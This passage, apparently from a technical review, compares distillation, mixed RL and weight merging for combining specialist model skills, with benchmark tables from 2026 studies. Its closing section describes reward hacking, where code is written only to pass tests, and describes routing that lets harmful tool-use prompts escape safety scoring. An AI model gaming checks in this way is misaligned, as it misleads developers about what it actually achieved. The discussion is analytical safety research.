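Routing also makes distillation and mixed RL equivalent in theory. Only $r_i$ scores responses to prompts from task $i$, so if training is exact and every run uses the same reference policy and KL penalty, mixed RL's optimal policy on those prompts matches specialist $i$'s. Distillation has the same optimum, so the two methods would behave identically on every training prompt, whatever weights the developer gave the tasks. Any difference in practice must come from incomplete training, the limits of a single network, or prompts outside the training tasks.

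*MOPD-Router* (2026) tests what happens when every specialist scores every response. If the student learns from the average of their scores, it learns from

$$\sum_i w_i \log \pi_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The averaged score is the log-probability under the token-by-token product of the specialists minus the student's own log-probability, apart from a term that is the same for every token at that position. Averaging the scores therefore trains the student towards that product. The researchers used three 4-billion-parameter specialists, trained for mathematics, code and instruction following. The table gives students' average scores on nine benchmarks.

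| How the specialists' scores were combined | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist per prompt | 37.5 | 50.6 |
| Equal average of all three | 35.8 | 48.2 |
| More weight to the more confident specialist | 37.5 | 50.5 |
| More weight to the more relevant specialist | 40.2 | 54.6 |
| The relevance rule, with only the prompt's own specialist | 37.8 | 51.8 |

The product did worse than routing. This makes sense for skills, because on a mathematics prompt two of the three specialists have no relevant training and dilute the score from the one that does. Weighting by confidence didn't help much, since the mathematics specialist was consistently more confident than the others, even on other subjects.

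At each token, the relevance rule, ExpertAlign, compares how the specialist's training changed the log-probabilities of the model it started from with how the specialist would now change the student's. It gives weight to a specialist only if the two changes point in a similar direction, which suggests that the correction reflects what the specialist learned. For instance, the instruction-following specialist gained weight when a mathematics answer had to follow a required format. With this rule, the other specialists added 2.4 and 2.8 points to the students' averages. Using one teacher per prompt is therefore a safe default for skills, but it discards some useful information.

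### Xiaomi's results

Ma and colleagues compared six ways of giving three skills to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. They scored each result on a scale where 0 matches the shared checkpoint's performance and 1 matches that of the specialist for that skill.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
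| Mixed RL | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' responses | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Reinforcement learning on one skill after another | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Plain weight averaging | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

Distillation had the highest average and the most even results, but its lead over mixed RL is less certain than it looks in the table. More than half of that lead comes from software engineering, where the distilled model solved 50.4% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and mixed RL solved 48.8%, a difference of eight problems. The researchers tried each problem once, so each score has a standard error of about two points.

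The low score for plain averaging mostly reflects the size of the step. Task arithmetic adds up the specialists' parameter changes, multiplies the sum by a chosen factor $\lambda$ and adds the result to the starting model:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

Plain averaging of three specialists is the same formula with $\lambda = 1/3$. It shrinks each specialist's change to a third, and the averaged model kept almost exactly a third of the gains. A different rule for combining the same specialists raised the score to 0.857, so the specialists were much more compatible than they appeared to be under plain averaging.

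The distilled student approached the specialists' level after about 25,000 instruction-following samples and 30,000 software samples, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 for each skill. But the student's sample counts exclude the specialists' own training, which took another 150,000 to 175,000 samples per skill.

After distilling once, Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the student and distilled again. The average rose from 0.937 to 0.986, but they didn't give mixed RL a similar amount of extra training.

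They also report results for MiMo-V2-Flash, a Xiaomi model with 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active for any one token.

| Benchmark | Before distillation | Specialist | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
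| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| τ²-Telecom (tool use) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |

In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the distilled model matched or slightly beat its specialists on five of the seven benchmarks. Pure distillation doesn't train a student to surpass its teachers, but this student also learned from a reward for verified results, which may explain some of the gains beyond the specialists. SMOPD's student similarly improved when it trained on its rewards as well as its teachers. Ma and colleagues don't report a mixed RL run at this scale, so the table shows that distillation works for a very large model but doesn't show whether it works better than mixed RL.

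### Other developers

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the same method with only two teachers. One specializes in reasoning and tool use, and the other in helpfulness, safety and conversation. The type of task determines which teacher scores a response. Motif 3 is another example.

*MOPD-Router* lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the other models whose developers have adopted the method. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash instead fine-tuned a student on responses that the specialists wrote.

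The adoption of distillation is weak evidence that it produces better models, because it also has practical advantages. Separate teams can develop the specialists at the same time, each with its own reward and settings. If a run fails, the developer restarts only that specialist, whereas a problem with one skill in mixed RL can mean restarting everything.

### Comparisons that narrow the gap

*To Mix or To Merge* (February 2026) compared the routes using Qwen3-4B-Base and five skills: mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. Distillation averaged 61.6 over nine benchmarks and mixed RL about 61.2. The best method of merging weights scored 61.0, while plain averaging scored 53.7. Mixed RL took about 10,100 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor), 58.3% of the 17,200 needed to train the five specialists and distill them. The researchers also cut each specialist's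 training to 200 steps, so that the five together had as many steps as the mixed run. Mixed RL then scored 4.15 points higher than the merged specialists.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, ran a similar comparison in August on two models, again with five skills. The average scores of mixed RL, distillation and task arithmetic differed by at most 1.4 points on either model. Mixed RL had the lowest average on the 4-billion-parameter model and the highest on the 8-billion-parameter one.

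The similar averages hide larger differences between skills. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks:

| Method | AIME 2025 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 39.2 | 42.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 41.4 | 37.0 |
| Mixed RL | 45.7 | 37.9 |
| Distillation | 37.1 | 42.8 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the skills relate. Training on mathematics, science or code also improves the other two, and the specialists' parameter changes point in partly similar directions. Mixed RL and task arithmetic can both use this overlap, so they beat the mathematics specialist. Instruction following gets little help from the other skills, and mixed RL and task arithmetic both lost part of that specialist's gain. Distillation stayed close to the relevant specialist on both benchmarks because it copies one specialist per prompt.

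All three methods improved the model's reliability more than they expanded the range of problems it could solve. When the researchers counted an AIME problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded, the merged models were indistinguishable from the starting model.

Wu and colleagues also compared how much compute the methods used, counting the combined training of the five specialists as one unit. Mixed RL used about 0.6 units. Distillation used less than 0.2, but it needs the specialists first, so its total was about twice that of mixed RL. Task arithmetic took only minutes once the specialists were trained.

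In October, Xie and colleagues argued that much of the reported advantage of distillation on the student's own responses comes from comparing it with poorly tuned alternatives. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of skills. One set combined mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other combined three multi-step interactive tasks: household tasks in a text-based simulation, online shopping and database queries. They tuned the learning rate separately for each distillation method and measured how much of the specialists' total gain each merged model recovered.

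Averaged over the two sets of skills, merging the weights recovered 99.0% of the gains on Qwen3-8B and 87.3% on Qwen3-1.7B. Averaged over the four models, it recovered 96.6% for the varied set of skills and 87.9% for the three interactive tasks. Mixed RL recovered between 92.3% and 103.5% in the eight combinations of model and skill set, and did better than on-policy distillation in five of them.

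Fine-tuning the student on the specialists' successful responses worked about as well as on-policy distillation. On Qwen3-8B it took 26 GPU-hours for the varied skills and 18 for the interactive tasks, compared with 383 and 416 for distillation. These figures leave out the compute used to generate the specialists' responses, which a developer can reuse in later runs. The learning rate alone changed the fine-tuned model's validation score by up to 11.3 points. Xie and colleagues also repeated an earlier comparison in which distillation had beaten fine-tuning by 31.2 to 25.7. With a better learning rate and only successful responses, fine-tuning reached 32.1, against 32.6 for distillation. They did not repeat Xiaomi's comparison, where fine-tuning scored 0.824, but poor tuning might explain part of that gap too.

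The next table shows the main comparisons. The weight-merging column gives the best rule in each comparison's main results, and the figures for Xie and colleagues are averages over their eight combinations.

| Comparison | Measure | Mixed RL | On-policy distillation | Weight merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 30B | Share of gains recovered | 88% | 94% | 86% |
| *To Mix or To Merge*, 4B | Average score | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.0 |
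| Wu and colleagues, 4B | Average score | 62.3 | 63.3 | 63.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | Average score | 54.6 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Xie and colleagues, 1.7B to 8B | Share of gains recovered | 99% | 97% | 92% |

No method wins consistently, though *MMVistaReason* (2026) is more favourable to distillation. It compares the methods on models of two sizes that reason about images. At each size, the better of two versions of distillation matched or beat mixed RL on all 15 benchmarks, though choosing the better version gives distillation a slight advantage.

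Developers can also merge the weights first and distil afterwards. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), students that started from the merged weights of four specialists scored 2.7 to 2.8 points higher after 50 training updates than a student that started from the base model. Starting from the best single specialist gave a score only 0.3 points lower than starting from the merged weights.

### Tasks outside the training data

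Most of these benchmarks test the skills the specialists were trained on. In November 2026, *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* examined other tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on different combinations of three mathematics datasets, then tested it on harder competition problems. The starting model averaged about 79%. Distillation lowered this average by 11.2 points and mixed RL lowered it by 15.7, even though both improved performance on the easier tests.

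The choice of benchmarks exaggerates the overall loss. The researchers counted a benchmark as outside the training tasks if any specialist scored 97% or less of the starting model's score on it, which selected tests where specialists had become worse. If anything, this should have put distillation at a disadvantage, because it copies the specialists. Its advantage over mixed RL is therefore more credible than the size of either method's loss.

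Other studies found smaller losses or none. Wu and colleagues saw no decline from any method on factual recall or reasoning over long texts, neither of which was in their training data. On skills outside the training set, Xie and colleagues found average losses of 2.5 points for on-policy distillation and 1.1 for mixed RL, the reverse of the order in the November study. The breadth of the training data may matter more than the method. In the November study, a student that learned school mathematics from a stronger 32-billion-parameter model still got worse at competition problems. When the researchers replaced a tenth of its training data with more varied problems, it beat the starting model on all five benchmarks.

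Routing is another remedy. In one experiment, the original model acted as the teacher on added coding prompts, to preserve what the student could already do. Compared with ordinary distillation, this improved five of eight scores outside the training task. It raised the AIME 2025 score by 6.7 points and lowered the school mathematics score by only 0.2.

On tasks that need two skills at once, students distilled from stronger outside models, with teachers for each skill, scored 18 to 24% below the best teacher. For example, a student that learned code and tool use solved 8.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 6.6% for the starting model, 7.8% for mixed RL and 9.8% for the teacher. Another student learned code and long-document reading and improved at each, but its score on questions about long programs stayed at 44%, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. Mixed RL scored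 46%, which is one more correct answer on the 50-question test.

A student's falling short of a stronger teacher doesn't show that merging damaged it, and mixed RL had a similar average shortfall (26%, compared with 24% for distillation). The results do show that a student can learn two skills from separate prompts and still combine them poorly. In a small arithmetic experiment where the combined task was easy for the model to learn, mixed RL eventually did better than distillation, which levelled off at 80 to 90% accuracy. The researchers didn't tune the balance between tasks for either method in their main experiments, so they don't claim that either generally combines skills better.

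### Skills, values and over-optimization

These comparisons are good evidence about skills. They use much larger training runs than most research on reward ensembles, and they show that one network can keep most of what several specialists learned. They also show that the choice of method affects cost more reliably than it affects average quality.

Reports from large training runs provide much less evidence about conflicting values, because two rewards never compete over the same response in those runs. Mathematics and instruction following may compete for a network's capacity, but a better answer to a mathematics problem doesn't usually make the model worse at following a different user's instructions. When values conflict, making a response better by one value can make that same response worse by another, so adding capacity doesn't remove the conflict.

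Routing can hide a conflict between values. Suppose a developer uses one teacher for tool use and another for safety, as Beam's developers do, and a user asks the model to use its tools for something harmful. If the routing rule classes the prompt as a tool-use task, the safety teacher never scores the response. The developer who wrote that rule has put tool use ahead of safety, perhaps without noticing. Average scores on separate tests of tool use and safety wouldn't reveal the problem. To find it, the developer would have to test prompts on which the two teachers give different answers.

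The comparisons are also poorly suited to measuring over-optimization, because most of their rewards come from programs that check answers, and the benchmarks apply similar checks to new questions. Verifiable rewards like these still allow reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wants. A program that checks whether code passes a set of tests will also reward code written only to pass those tests, and a benchmark with the same weakness would count this as an improvement. The statement in *To Mix or To Merge* that verifiable rewards eliminate reward hacking is therefore too strong.

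Distillation passes such errors on to the student, like a teacher's other faults. At best, pure distillation limits further damage, because it doesn't train the student to exploit the reward more than its teacher did. Adding an outcome reward, as Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2-Flash, removes that limit, so the student can surpass its teachers if the reward is reliable or over-optimize more than they did if it is faulty.
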